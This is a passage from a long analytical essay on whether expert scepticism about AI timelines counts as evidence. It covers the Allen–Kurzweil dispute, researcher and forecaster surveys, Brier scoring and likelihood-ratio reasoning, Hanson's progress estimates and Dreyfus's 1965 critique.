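# Expert Scepticism about AI Timelines: When It Is Evidence and How Forecasters Should Weigh It

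## The dispute over expert doubt and the terms it needs

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI capability will exist, given either as a date or as a set of probabilities over dates. People argue most about human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Many specialists have doubted that it would come soon, and forecasters disagree about how to interpret that doubt. Specialists may see difficulties that outsiders miss, or they may be too involved in the work to see where it is going. Here, a sceptic is someone who expects a given AI capability late or never, and an optimist is someone who expects it soon.

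Both readings appeared in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, about a week apart. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves took the sceptics' side in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They expected the singularity, the supposed point at which ever smarter machines outrun all human capabilities, to be "a very long time coming". They argued that nobody can write the software for such machines without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and that this understanding comes irregularly and gets harder to extend as research advances, which they called the complexity brake.

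Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whose book title they had reversed, replied on 19 October. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that the two men seemed not to have read the book and had cited only an essay of his from 2001. Kurzweil (2005) argues in the book, *The Singularity Is Near*, that technological progress speeds up exponentially, so machines will have all human knowledge and proficiency within several decades. He says specialists miss this because they are absorbed in the problems in front of them, a failing he calls scientist's pessimism.

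The dispute involves two easily confused events, human-level AI and the singularity. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI timelines, summarises the article in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* as an argument that human-level AI will not arrive by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. But Kurzweil gave an earlier date for human-level AI. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, he said that by 2029 computers would match and then exceed people in the areas where people were still ahead. He could therefore be wrong about 2029 and right about 2045, and Allen and Greaves could be right about the singularity even if human-level AI arrived well before it. As of December 2026, neither date has come.

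### Hard, late, impossible

People use "expert pessimism" for at least three different claims: that a problem is hard, that its solution is far off, and that it has no solution. Kurzweil has faced more than one of them. In his reply, he lists the objections to his earlier work, including both "the brain is too complicated" and the separate objection that some of the brain's capabilities "inherently cannot be replicated in software".

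The difficulty of a problem does not by itself show that its solution is far off. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained why he had not chosen to spend his life worrying about the singularity. His main reason was also his reason for not spending it on P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. In both cases, there are vastly easier prerequisite questions that nobody can answer yet. That is a good reason to work on something else, but concluding that the singularity is far also requires an estimate of how long the prerequisites will take.

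Allen and Greaves do claim that the singularity will come late. They "suppose this kind of singularity might one day occur", so showing that machine intelligence is possible does not answer them. But they give no measured rate of progress. AI Impacts makes this complaint in its assessment, saying it is hard to know from qualitative statements about slow progress and a long distance whether research will reach a particular place by a particular date.

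The claim that AI is impossible is much stronger, and fewer people make it outright. Douglas Hofstadter, an AI researcher whom Kurzweil quotes, comes near it when he suggests that human brains may be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's brain is. He only suggests that this could be true, and it would rule out only the routes to AI that depend on humans understanding their own brains. Kurzweil also complains of sceptics who treat whatever AI can't yet do as something only humans will ever do.

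Other statements sound like claims of impossibility but aren't. An AI researcher writing in Scroll.in has "considerable doubt" that the singularity is inevitable, since half a century of work has shown how hard it is to build even modest intelligence and nobody has built a system that recursively improves itself. Doubting that something is inevitable is compatible with thinking it likely, or even likely soon, so it would misrepresent him to count him among those who say it can't happen.

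The distinction between calling a machine impossible, far off or hard to build matters because different evidence bears on each claim. One working example refutes the claim that the machine is impossible. The claim that it is far off is wrong only if the machine arrives early, and critics can't check that when the only date given is "a very long time." The claim that it is hard to build can still be true after someone builds it, since people do solve hard problems. Anyone who says the machine is impossible also implies that it won't come soon, but someone who only calls it hard has said nothing about when it will come, and so isn't yet a sceptic in the sense used here.

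When human-level AI will arrive is a separate question from whether it will be good for people, but the words "optimist" and "pessimist" are used for both. In their opening paragraph, Allen and Greaves call Kurzweil "a bit more optimistic" than Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the singularity. They mean that Kurzweil has a happier picture of life afterwards. On timing, they put the two men in the same camp. Bill Joy, the computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, is a clearer example. Kurzweil recalls a 2003 conference on the next fifty years at which he and Joy were almost the only speakers to allow for exponential change, and adds that they disagree about what the changes will mean. Kurzweil calls the singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian" and expects it to amplify people's destructive inclinations along with everything else. In this report, someone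 who expects human-level AI in three years and dreads it counts as an optimist. This usage sounds odd, but it keeps feelings about the outcome out of an argument about dates.

### Whose doubt?

The writer in Scroll.in considers it significant that believers in the singularity are usually futurists or philosophers rather than AI researchers. This matters only if AI researchers are the right experts to ask, and at least four groups could reasonably be considered experts.

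The largest body of opinion comes from AI researchers in general. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Assuming science continues undisrupted, the respondents in aggregate gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060, so an account of what AI experts think depends on which year's survey it uses.

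Researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad rather than specialised abilities, expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of predictions by who made them, and converted each into roughly the first year in which its author seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. As of 2015, AGI researchers predicted earlier dates than other AI researchers, by about five years among the most optimistic in each group and by sixty or more among the least optimistic. Futurists looked about as optimistic as the AGI researchers. People outside these groups were substantially more sceptical than the AI researchers.

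People with no particular expertise expected AGI latest, and the technical people closest to the goal were among those who expected it earliest, which fits badly with the idea that technical knowledge breeds doubt and ignorance breeds enthusiasm. Selection may explain much of this pattern, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on this bias. The gap is around two decades between AGI researchers and AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. Real expertise could also produce these gaps, according to the same page. Selection also works in the other direction, because if optimists leave for AGI research, the people who stay behind will be too doubtful on average.

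Neuroscientists seem the natural authorities on AI timelines if you accept Allen and Greaves's premise that AI has to wait for an understanding of the brain. *What are memories made of?* (2025) surveyed neuroscientists about when a whole brain emulation of a human, a working computer copy of a brain, would be achieved. The median participant gave a 10% chance by 2075, 50% by around 2125 and 90% by 2200. These very late dates are for emulation, which is only one conceivable way to get human-level AI. Anyone who quotes 2125 as the experts' date for human-level AI has assumed that emulation is the only way.

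Superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments, know less about the technology and more about forecasting. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, reports that 33 of them gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048 when surveyed in 2022. They were more sceptical than the AI researchers, who gave twice that probability, by 2047, to an event that seems, if anything, more demanding. But in 2023 Samotsvety, another team of highly successful forecasters, gave a similar probability, about 28%, to AGI by 2030, 18 years sooner. 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety had engaged much more deeply with AI, that the 2022 forecasts came before ChatGPT, and that the 2022 group had already been wrong about how fast the computing power used in training would grow. It is hard to say how much of the gap each of these explains.

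### Probabilities and how to score them

Allen and Greaves gave no probabilities, and Kurzweil tends to give single years. A probability forecast is more useful to anyone who wants to check it later. The surveyed researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at everything by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. These are two points on one curve, which puts half its weight on dates after 2047 or on never, so 2047 is not a predicted arrival date. The same survey also covered narrower milestones, such as an AI building a payment processing site, to which researchers gave at least a 50% chance by 2028. Forecasts like these can be scored while the dispute is still going on.

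The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome across all questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For example, a sceptic might give some AI capability a 10% chance of existing by the end of next year, while an optimist gives it 40%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
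| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptic, 10% | (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 | (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01 |
| Optimist, 40% | (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 | (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16 |

If the capability arrives, the optimist scores much better than the sceptic, despite having thought it probably wouldn't. The optimist's 0.36 is still worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get, whatever happens, by answering 50% to every question. If the two gave the same answers to a long list of similar questions, the sceptic would score better overall if fewer than a quarter of the events happened, and the optimist would if more did.

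Forecasters gain nothing by shading their probabilities. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero when *q* = *p*, so stating a probability that is too high or too low worsens the expected score. The forecaster can't control the second term, which is large when *p* is near 50% and tiny when the outcome is nearly certain. Comparing two people's Brier scores is therefore only fair if they answered the same questions, or at least equally difficult ones.

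Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% will happen. One surprise therefore doesn't show that the sceptic in the table is poorly calibrated, since the sceptic expected occasional surprises. Ten surprises in twenty such forecasts would suggest poor calibration.

A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated but not very useful. Suppose 8 of 20 questions resolve yes. Someone who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.24. Someone else gives 70% to ten of the questions, of which seven resolve yes, and 10% to the other ten, of which one does. That person is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.15, because their forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. If specialists know something that outsiders don't, one sign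 should be that their forecasts make this separation better.

### What AI can do in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the maintainers and users of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in September. *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all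 time* (Euronews, 2026) reports that some people now wonder whether superintelligence has begun.

This disproved some old doubts. Matt Ridley recounts in a column on the debate that in 2011 Allen dismissed Watson, the IBM computer that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, saying its knowledge was brittle and domain-specific. That was a reasonable criticism of Watson, but Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to draft letters and write software. Nobody can now claim that machines are incapable of original work on the hardest problems in mathematics. Whether machines will outperform people at every task, and by when, is still open.

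## When an expert's doubt counts as evidence

Many people who work on AI think human-level AI is a long way off, and sceptics often argue that they should know. This appeal to authority is stronger than it sounds, but it depends on four premises.

1. Specialists see obstacles that outsiders miss.
2. Their doubt would be weaker if the obstacles were smaller.
3. The obstacles govern the date, so bigger obstacles mean a later arrival.
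4. No bias would have produced the same doubt anyway.

A biased expert would be sceptical regardless of the obstacles, so the fourth premise overlaps with the second. They are still worth separating, because a forecaster who knows the direction of a bias can correct for it.

### What specialists can see

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) counts someone as an expert in a subject only if they have many true beliefs about it, more than most people have, and can apply them to new questions. On that definition, we should expect specialists to see obstacles that outsiders miss, and people who build AI systems spend much of their time finding out where those systems fail.

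The early history of AI contains an awkward counterexample, which *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes at length. In 1955, four researchers, including Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, proposed the Dartmouth summer project that gave AI its name. They were as expert on AI as anyone at the time, but they wrongly thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in the field, attacked its claims in 1965. He correctly predicted that the optimism of the day would fade, citing the ambiguity of language and the importance of context.

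A sceptic can reply that the Dartmouth group had hardly had a chance to meet the obstacles, since the field didn't exist yet. The group also erred by being too optimistic, so its failure is no reason to dismiss sceptical experts. I would credit Dreyfus with foresight only about that period, though, because he also claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of language, which language models now handle routinely.

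### What one doubter is worth

Goldman treats an expert's opinion as evidence like any other. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the opinion is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose "near" means human-level AI will arrive within twenty years, and "far" means it won't. Suppose a typical expert would express doubt with probability 0.9 if AI is far and 0.5 if it is near. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. A forecaster updates by multiplying their prior odds by this ratio, so even odds become 1.8 to 1 in favour of "far", which is a probability of 1.8 / 2.8, or 64%.

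This is a modest shift. A forecaster who started at 20% for "far" would end at 31%. An expert who does not doubt would move the forecaster more. On the same assumptions, an expert has no doubts with probability 0.1 if AI is far and 0.5 if it is near, so a forecaster who started at 50% for "far" would fall to 17%. Anyone who quotes doubters without looking for insiders who disagree is therefore leaving out the more informative opinions.

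If experts would doubt a forecast with probability 0.9 whether or not it is correct, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their doubt doesn't change the probability that the forecast is correct. This holds however eminent they are and however sure they sound.

There is a decent case that the ratio is close to 1. Researchers work on whatever doesn't work yet, so they will face unsolved problems right up until they solve the last one. If unsolved problems are enough to make them doubt, they will doubt in every year, including the last.

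But between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, which is hard to explain if researchers stay doubtful whatever happens. The change doesn't show that they moved far enough, or that 1.8 is the right number. For an individual doubter, it is useful to check whether they named an obstacle in advance and became less doubtful when someone overcame it. A doubter who moves to a new obstacle each time may be right, since there can be several, but their doubt becomes weaker evidence of how many remain.

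### Ten doubters with one reason

If ten experts doubted independently, the forecaster could multiply the odds of "far" by 1.8 ten times. The combined ratio would be about 357, which would turn even odds into a 99.7% probability of "far". But the doubts of real experts are almost never independent enough to justify this calculation.

According to Goldman, a second expert adds evidence only if, once the first has expressed an opinion, the second is more likely to agree if that opinion is true than if it is false. Suppose that when one expert doubts, a colleague also doubts with probability 0.95 if AI is far and 0.9 if it is near. The colleague's doubt has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06, so the forecaster's probability that AI is far rises from 64% to about 66%. If the colleague were equally likely to agree in both cases, their opinion would add nothing, even if they sometimes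 disagreed.

This can happen even if the experts don't copy each other. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex from the way it struts, and one woman, Dawn, who judges it from the way it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say male and Dawn says female, an onlooker should be 50% confident that the chicken is male. Even if the millions have never met, anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree, so their judgments count as a single judgment.

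Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that, for numerical estimates such as dates, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* equally accurate experts whose errors all have the same pairwise correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts, or even a thousand, are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

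Probabilities behave similarly. In an example from *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), two experts with a correlation of 0.95 assign probabilities of 70% and 80% to an event with a prior probability of 50%. The combined forecast is 76%. If the experts were independent, the paper's weights would give about 88%, higher than either expert's answer, because each would add a separate reason to expect the event.

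Some philosophers think Goldman's principle goes too far. *When experts disagree* (2006) rejects it as a general rule and says that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett discusses Jennifer Lackey's point that people who rely on someone else's opinion often check it first. Barnett accepts that checking can count, but only if it might have changed the answer. Suppose Beth gets 90% of exam questions right, and Chad copies her but catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. When the two agree, the answer is right about 95% of the time. If Chad looks over her work but never changes anything, the figure stays at 90%.

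For AI, how much weight the ten experts' agreement deserves depends on what they agree about. If ten laboratories have each tried and failed to make a robot fold laundry, their failures are fairly good independent evidence that folding laundry is hard. If all ten then conclude that human-level AI is fifty years away because robots can't fold laundry, they have each made the same inference from a difficulty to a date, and ten failures may support that inference no better than one would.

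### What is hard now, and when it will be solved

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts are any good. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed much of the disagreement to which fields researchers chose to study. Those who studied decisions tended to look at fields such as clinical psychology and found poor judgement, while those who studied cognition looked at fields such as physics and found skill. Shanteau concluded that expert performance depends on the task. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

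Armstrong and colleagues reproduce his list of the task features that separate the two groups, and place AI prediction firmly in the group where experts perform poorly. But "AI prediction" covers two tasks that differ greatly on these features.

| Experts judge well when | Experts judge badly when | "What is hard now?" | "When will it be solved?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The thing judged is static | It keeps changing | Fairly static during a test | Changing |
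| They judge things | They judge behaviour | Mostly things | Also the behaviour of researchers and funders |
| They agree on what they are judging | They disagree | Often agree | Often disagree about what would count |
| The problem is more predictable | It is less predictable | More | Less |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | Good | Good |
| The task is repetitive | It is unique | Repeated | Happens once per capability |
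| Feedback is available | It isn't | Within days or weeks | After years or decades |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is | Tests and benchmarks | Largely judgement |
| The problem breaks into parts | It doesn't | Usually | Sometimes |
| Decision aids are common | They are rare | Common | Some trend models |

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had spent his admiring the judgement of people like fire commanders. They agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn them. A fire commander who senses that a floor is about to give way meets both conditions, unlike the political experts in Philip Tetlock's long study, whose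 long-term forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers.

Kahneman and Klein also noticed that the same professional can be skilled at one task and not at another, which they call fractionated expertise. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Finance professionals may know a company very well and get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term judgements is slow, sparse and ambiguous. Their skill in the areas they know well makes them too confident in their long-term judgements.

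An AI researcher who says that current systems can't do some task has usually watched them fail at it, and will soon hear if one succeeds. The same researcher may have forecast the date of human-level AI only two or three times, without yet learning whether any of those forecasts was right. Their doubt about today's systems therefore deserves a lot of weight, much more than their doubt that human-level AI will arrive by 2050. They should be more reliable when they doubt that it will arrive by next year, because that judgment is closer to the ones they get feedback on.

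This finding has limits. Experts can sometimes predict well, as they did with the Higgs boson. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, not about dates worked out from an explicit model. Armstrong and colleagues think the best predictions probably come from models that break the problem into parts. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that nobody at AI Impacts, which published it, had checked how badly experts perform in the fields Shanteau lists as "poor", or whether AI belongs among them.

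Even a perfect account of the obstacles might not show when they will be overcome. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish grind, where hard work and resources will reliably get the job done, from insight, which requires a new idea. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take. As an example of insight, Armstrong and colleagues give the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved in 2014, and ask how anyone could predict when that would change. Alpöge and Claude found the proof twelve years later. The problem had not become any easier, but the tools had improved, and a number theorist's sense of how hard the problem was contained little information about that improvement.

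The remaining obstacles are some evidence about the date, though they don't determine it. If nobody has any idea how to solve a necessary problem, a solution next month is less likely than if three groups have nearly working prototypes. This helps forecasters with estimates for the next few years, but it can't help them judge whether the wait will be thirty years or a hundred.

### Optimists by selection, doubters by habit

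Optimists tend to enter the field, and people who expect AI soon are more likely to say so in print. AI Impacts estimates that the second effect makes publicly predicted dates earlier by less than a decade, and it knows of no other plausible bias of substantial size. If that is right, doubt from insiders is stronger evidence than it looks, because it comes from people who started out hopeful.

Money can have the same effect. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-funded ones. An unfavourable result in a company-funded study is therefore striking. Goldman also warns that a whole research community might oversell its results to attract funding. An AI researcher who tells funders that the field's goal is far off is resisting that temptation.

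However, experts also tend to be cautious by professional habit. A researcher who wrongly predicts human-level AI in ten years will still be working when the mistake becomes clear, while one who predicts it in fifty years will probably have retired before the date arrives. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers typically resist giving judgements outside their competence, which is a virtue. But declining to give a date is different from giving a late one, and people who quote cautious researchers sometimes confuse the two.

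These biases don't simply cancel out. Suppose half the field are optimists whom nothing could shake, and the other half are like the expert who doubts with probability 0.9 if AI is far and 0.5 if it is near. The chance that a randomly chosen insider doubts falls to 0.45 if AI is far and 0.25 if it is near, but the ratio is still 1.8, so one insider's doubt is as strong evidence as before. Insiders' doubt is stronger evidence if the optimists can be persuaded but need more evidence than others do. If an optimist would doubt with probability 0.6 when AI is far and 0.2 when it is near, the ratio is 3, and that optimist's doubt would move a forecaster from even odds to 75% for "far".

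Habitual doubters weaken the evidence more. If half of the field would doubt out of caution whatever the evidence, the probabilities rise to 0.95 and 0.75. The ratio drops to 1.27, and even odds move only to 56%. Nobody has measured how common such people are, so we can't tell from this calculation which bias has the larger effect. But it does give forecasters a reason to ask whether a particular doubter has ever been optimistic about anything in the field.

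Robin Hanson, now an economist, went into AI because he was optimistic about it. In 1983, as a physics graduate student, he read about dramatic new AI demonstrations, concluded that machines must be getting close to human thinking, and left for Silicon Valley, where he did AI research for nine years. He now says that he was quite wrong and expects AGI around 2150. His reason is that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950 and people keep misjudging the distance. He would reach the same conclusion by that reasoning even in a decade when the demonstrations did show that AGI was close. It is a fair argument for starting with a low probability, but a forecaster who has already allowed for past false alarms shouldn't count it again as inside knowledge, even though it comes from someone who entered the field as an optimist.

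### Hanson's survey of how far AI had come

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports Hanson's view that nobody should believe AI researchers who give fifty-year timescales, partly because their answers change when the question is worded differently, for instance by asking when most people will lose their jobs. To get better evidence, he asked experts about the past instead, which they have at least lived through.

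In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson describes asking AI researchers how far their areas had come in twenty years. He began in 2012 at a conference on uncertainty in AI. He guessed that his own area had come 5–10% of the way from its starting point to human-level abilities over that time, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others there with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Until 2017 he asked researchers he met at workshops, talks and private events the same question, and added their answers to the post. He asked them to judge each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because otherwise they could pick the areas that had done well in hindsight.

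If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace, it needs 20 / *f* years in total, of which 20 / *f* − 20 remain. At 7.5%, the middle of Hanson's range, that is about 267 years in total, with 247 still to go. Estimates calculated this way from the individual answers vary enormously.

| Subfield, respondent and year | Progress in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
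| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations humans can understand (Husfeldt, 2017) | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |
| Computer-assisted training (Hall, 2013); robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell, 2012); early vision (Meese, 2014); big data (Kelley, 2015); robotics (Legault, 2016) | 5% | 380 |
| Knowledge representation (Shanahan, 2012); constraint reasoning (Rossi, 2015); language (Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 180 |
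| Language (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction (Faltings, 2013; Kautz, 2016) | already past human level | none |

Hanson concluded that at current rates AI probably had at least a century to go, and perhaps many centuries. That is a strong conclusion to base on about fifteen people he happened to meet, and later respondents could have read his own figure of 5–10% before they answered. The result is also very sensitive to the percentage used, since changing it from 5% to 10% shifts the estimate by 200 years. Estimating what fraction of the distance has been covered also requires knowing the total, and Hanson himself says that nobody has a good sense of how much research human-level AI will take.

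A larger survey gave much earlier dates. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same straight-line method to the answers 107 machine learning researchers gave to a similar question in 2016. The median was 36 years from 2020, against 372 for Hanson's respondents. Part of the gap comes from experience, because Hanson only asked people with at least twenty years in their field. For the eight people in the 2016 survey with that much experience, the median was 142 years. They may have had a better sense of the distance, or most of the progress may have come in recent years, which made up a smaller share of their longer careers.

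The answers also conflict with the dates AI researchers give when asked for one. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that surveys put human-level AI thirty or forty years away, while most subfields had apparently covered only 5–10% of the distance in twenty years, with little sign of acceleration. She suggested that Hanson's small sample might have overrepresented slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress. Whatever the explanation, a sceptic who cites "the experts" has to choose between two sets of answers that imply dates centuries apart.

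In AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), the answers about the pace of progress have aged best. According to the summary, only one respondent had observed acceleration, but the table below it lists four. Three of the four answered between July 2015 and July 2016, and all three placed the acceleration within the previous five years. One of them was Henry Kautz, whose 10% for language implies human-level performance in 2196 if projected in a straight line. Ten years after he answered, general-purpose language models draft letters, write software and help to prove theorems, and 2196 looks far too late. The projection ignores that Kautz also told Hanson progress in language was noticeably speeding up.

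## Real difficulties and the dates inferred from them

Kautz may well have been right about how little of the distance language research had covered by 2016, even though the date projected from his answer looks far too late. The sceptics' third premise, that the obstacles determine the date, can fail if someone solves a real difficulty quickly, finds a way round it, or builds a machine that doesn't need it solved.

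Suppose a sceptic says that some difficulty will delay human-level AI until at least 2040, and is 90% sure that the difficulty is real. If it is, they think there is a 50% chance that human-level AI requires solving it and, if so, a 60% chance that nobody will solve it by 2040. On these estimates, the chance that the difficulty delays human-level AI until then is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%. Sceptics usually argue for the first number, but two of the best-known sceptical arguments went wrong on the other two.

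### Dreyfus and the box in the pen

Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, begins with predictions that Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, made in 1957. Simon expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus compared such predictions with the field's progress. In 1960 a ten-year-old beginner had beaten the chess program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, and the program hadn't improved since. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and the main result was a better understanding of how complicated syntax and meaning are. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had made a prediction that had already failed by 1965. He wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that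 machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963.

He saw the same pattern of quick success on simple cases followed by a stall in game playing, problem solving and translation. For translation, he quoted an explanation from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on it. Researchers had solved many problems in the first year and thought a working system was close, but those problems were the easiest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

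Dreyfus attributed all the stalls to the programs' inability to handle information in the ways people do. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece on the board, because things at the edge of awareness can still draw attention. Someone solving a logic problem sees which features matter before trying any steps. People also use context to make a sentence only as precise as they need. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, who might be a mile away.

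Bar-Hillel gave the best example, the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about Little John looking for his toy box. Readers know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, so they don't notice the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work out which pen was meant. He also dismissed the idea of giving the computer an encyclopedia, because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite.

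This was a very good diagnosis of the programs of 1965, and Armstrong and colleagues call it "astoundingly prescient". Researchers later spent decades typing common-sense facts into computers by hand, and this never produced fluent translation. Dreyfus even identified a solution, writing that the only way to make a computer understand and translate a natural language was to program it to learn about the world. But he immediately ruled this out too, arguing that learning a language takes the same human abilities that the computer lacks.

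That step failed because language models learn from enormous amounts of text, without anyone listing the sizes of pens, and they interpret the sentence about the box correctly. It is debatable whether they have anything like the human abilities Dreyfus described, but a forecaster doesn't have to settle that to predict when machines will translate well.

Chess programmers avoided the difficulty by making computers search far more positions than a person does. Dreyfus quotes an estimate that a human player considers well under 100 positions before a move. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million a second, without anything like a person's sense of which ones to consider.

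Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas and gave a verdict on each, which makes his argument easier to check than most.

| Area | His examples | His verdict on digital computers | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Programs could already do this |
| Simple formal | Draughts, noughts and crosses | Programmable | Programs could already do much of this |
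| Complex formal | Chess, go, proofs in undecidable mathematics | Programmable only to a small extent | Programs beat the chess champion in 1997 and a top go player in 2016, and Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |
| Non-formal | Riddles, natural language, distorted patterns | Totally intractable | Language models translate and converse |

Dreyfus was right about the two easy areas and wrong about the two hard ones. He had also conceded much of what his opponents needed. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a physical device that does what the brain does, but objected that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take too long. He also admitted that there was "no way to fix a limit" to how closely clever shortcuts might approximate human performance. After these concessions, he still had a strong case about the knowledge and hardware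 of 1965, but he concluded that "the boundary is near" and that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could work because he could not imagine how one would.

Dreyfus didn't think intelligent machines were impossible. The alchemists in his title failed because nobody can turn lead into gold by chemistry, but physicists managed it centuries later by working on the nucleus. He thought AI also had to be approached at a different level, which to him meant using a machine that wasn't a digital computer. He and his brother Stuart later described two rival schools of AI. One used logic and modelled intelligence as problem solving, while the other used statistics, modelled intelligence as learning and tried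 to simulate the interactions of neurons. Today's language models descend from the second school and run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was largely right that the field needed a different approach but wrong that it needed a different kind of machine.

A forecaster who read Dreyfus's "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" in 1965 should have cut the probability of Simon's ten-year predictions to almost zero. The paper was much less useful for judging whether what Simon predicted would happen by 1997, by 2026 or never.

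### Allen and Greaves's three routes

Allen and Greaves had a more modest conclusion than Dreyfus, since they only said that the singularity was a long way off. AI Impacts reconstructs their case as an argument about human-level AI by 2045, which goes roughly like this:

1. Human-level AI needs better software as well as faster hardware.
2. The software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
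3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045.
4. Nobody is likely to copy a brain by then, because a good scan is useless without knowing how the parts behave.
5. Nobody is likely to build an equivalent from scratch by then, because AI research is far from doing so and isn't accelerating exponentially.
6. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

The complexity brake supports both the third step and the fifth, since each advance takes more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories than the last. Allen and Greaves thought the brain was especially hard to understand because evolution has refined each of its circuits individually, unlike the billions of identical transistors in a computer's memory. What scientists learn about one circuit may therefore not apply to the next.

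It is unclear how widely the brake applies. The economist Arnold Kling extends it to cancer and macroeconomics in *The Complexity Brake*, saying that researchers in these fields make a lot of progress until the brake slows them. One of his readers objected that the world had looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had exposed complexity nobody had known about.

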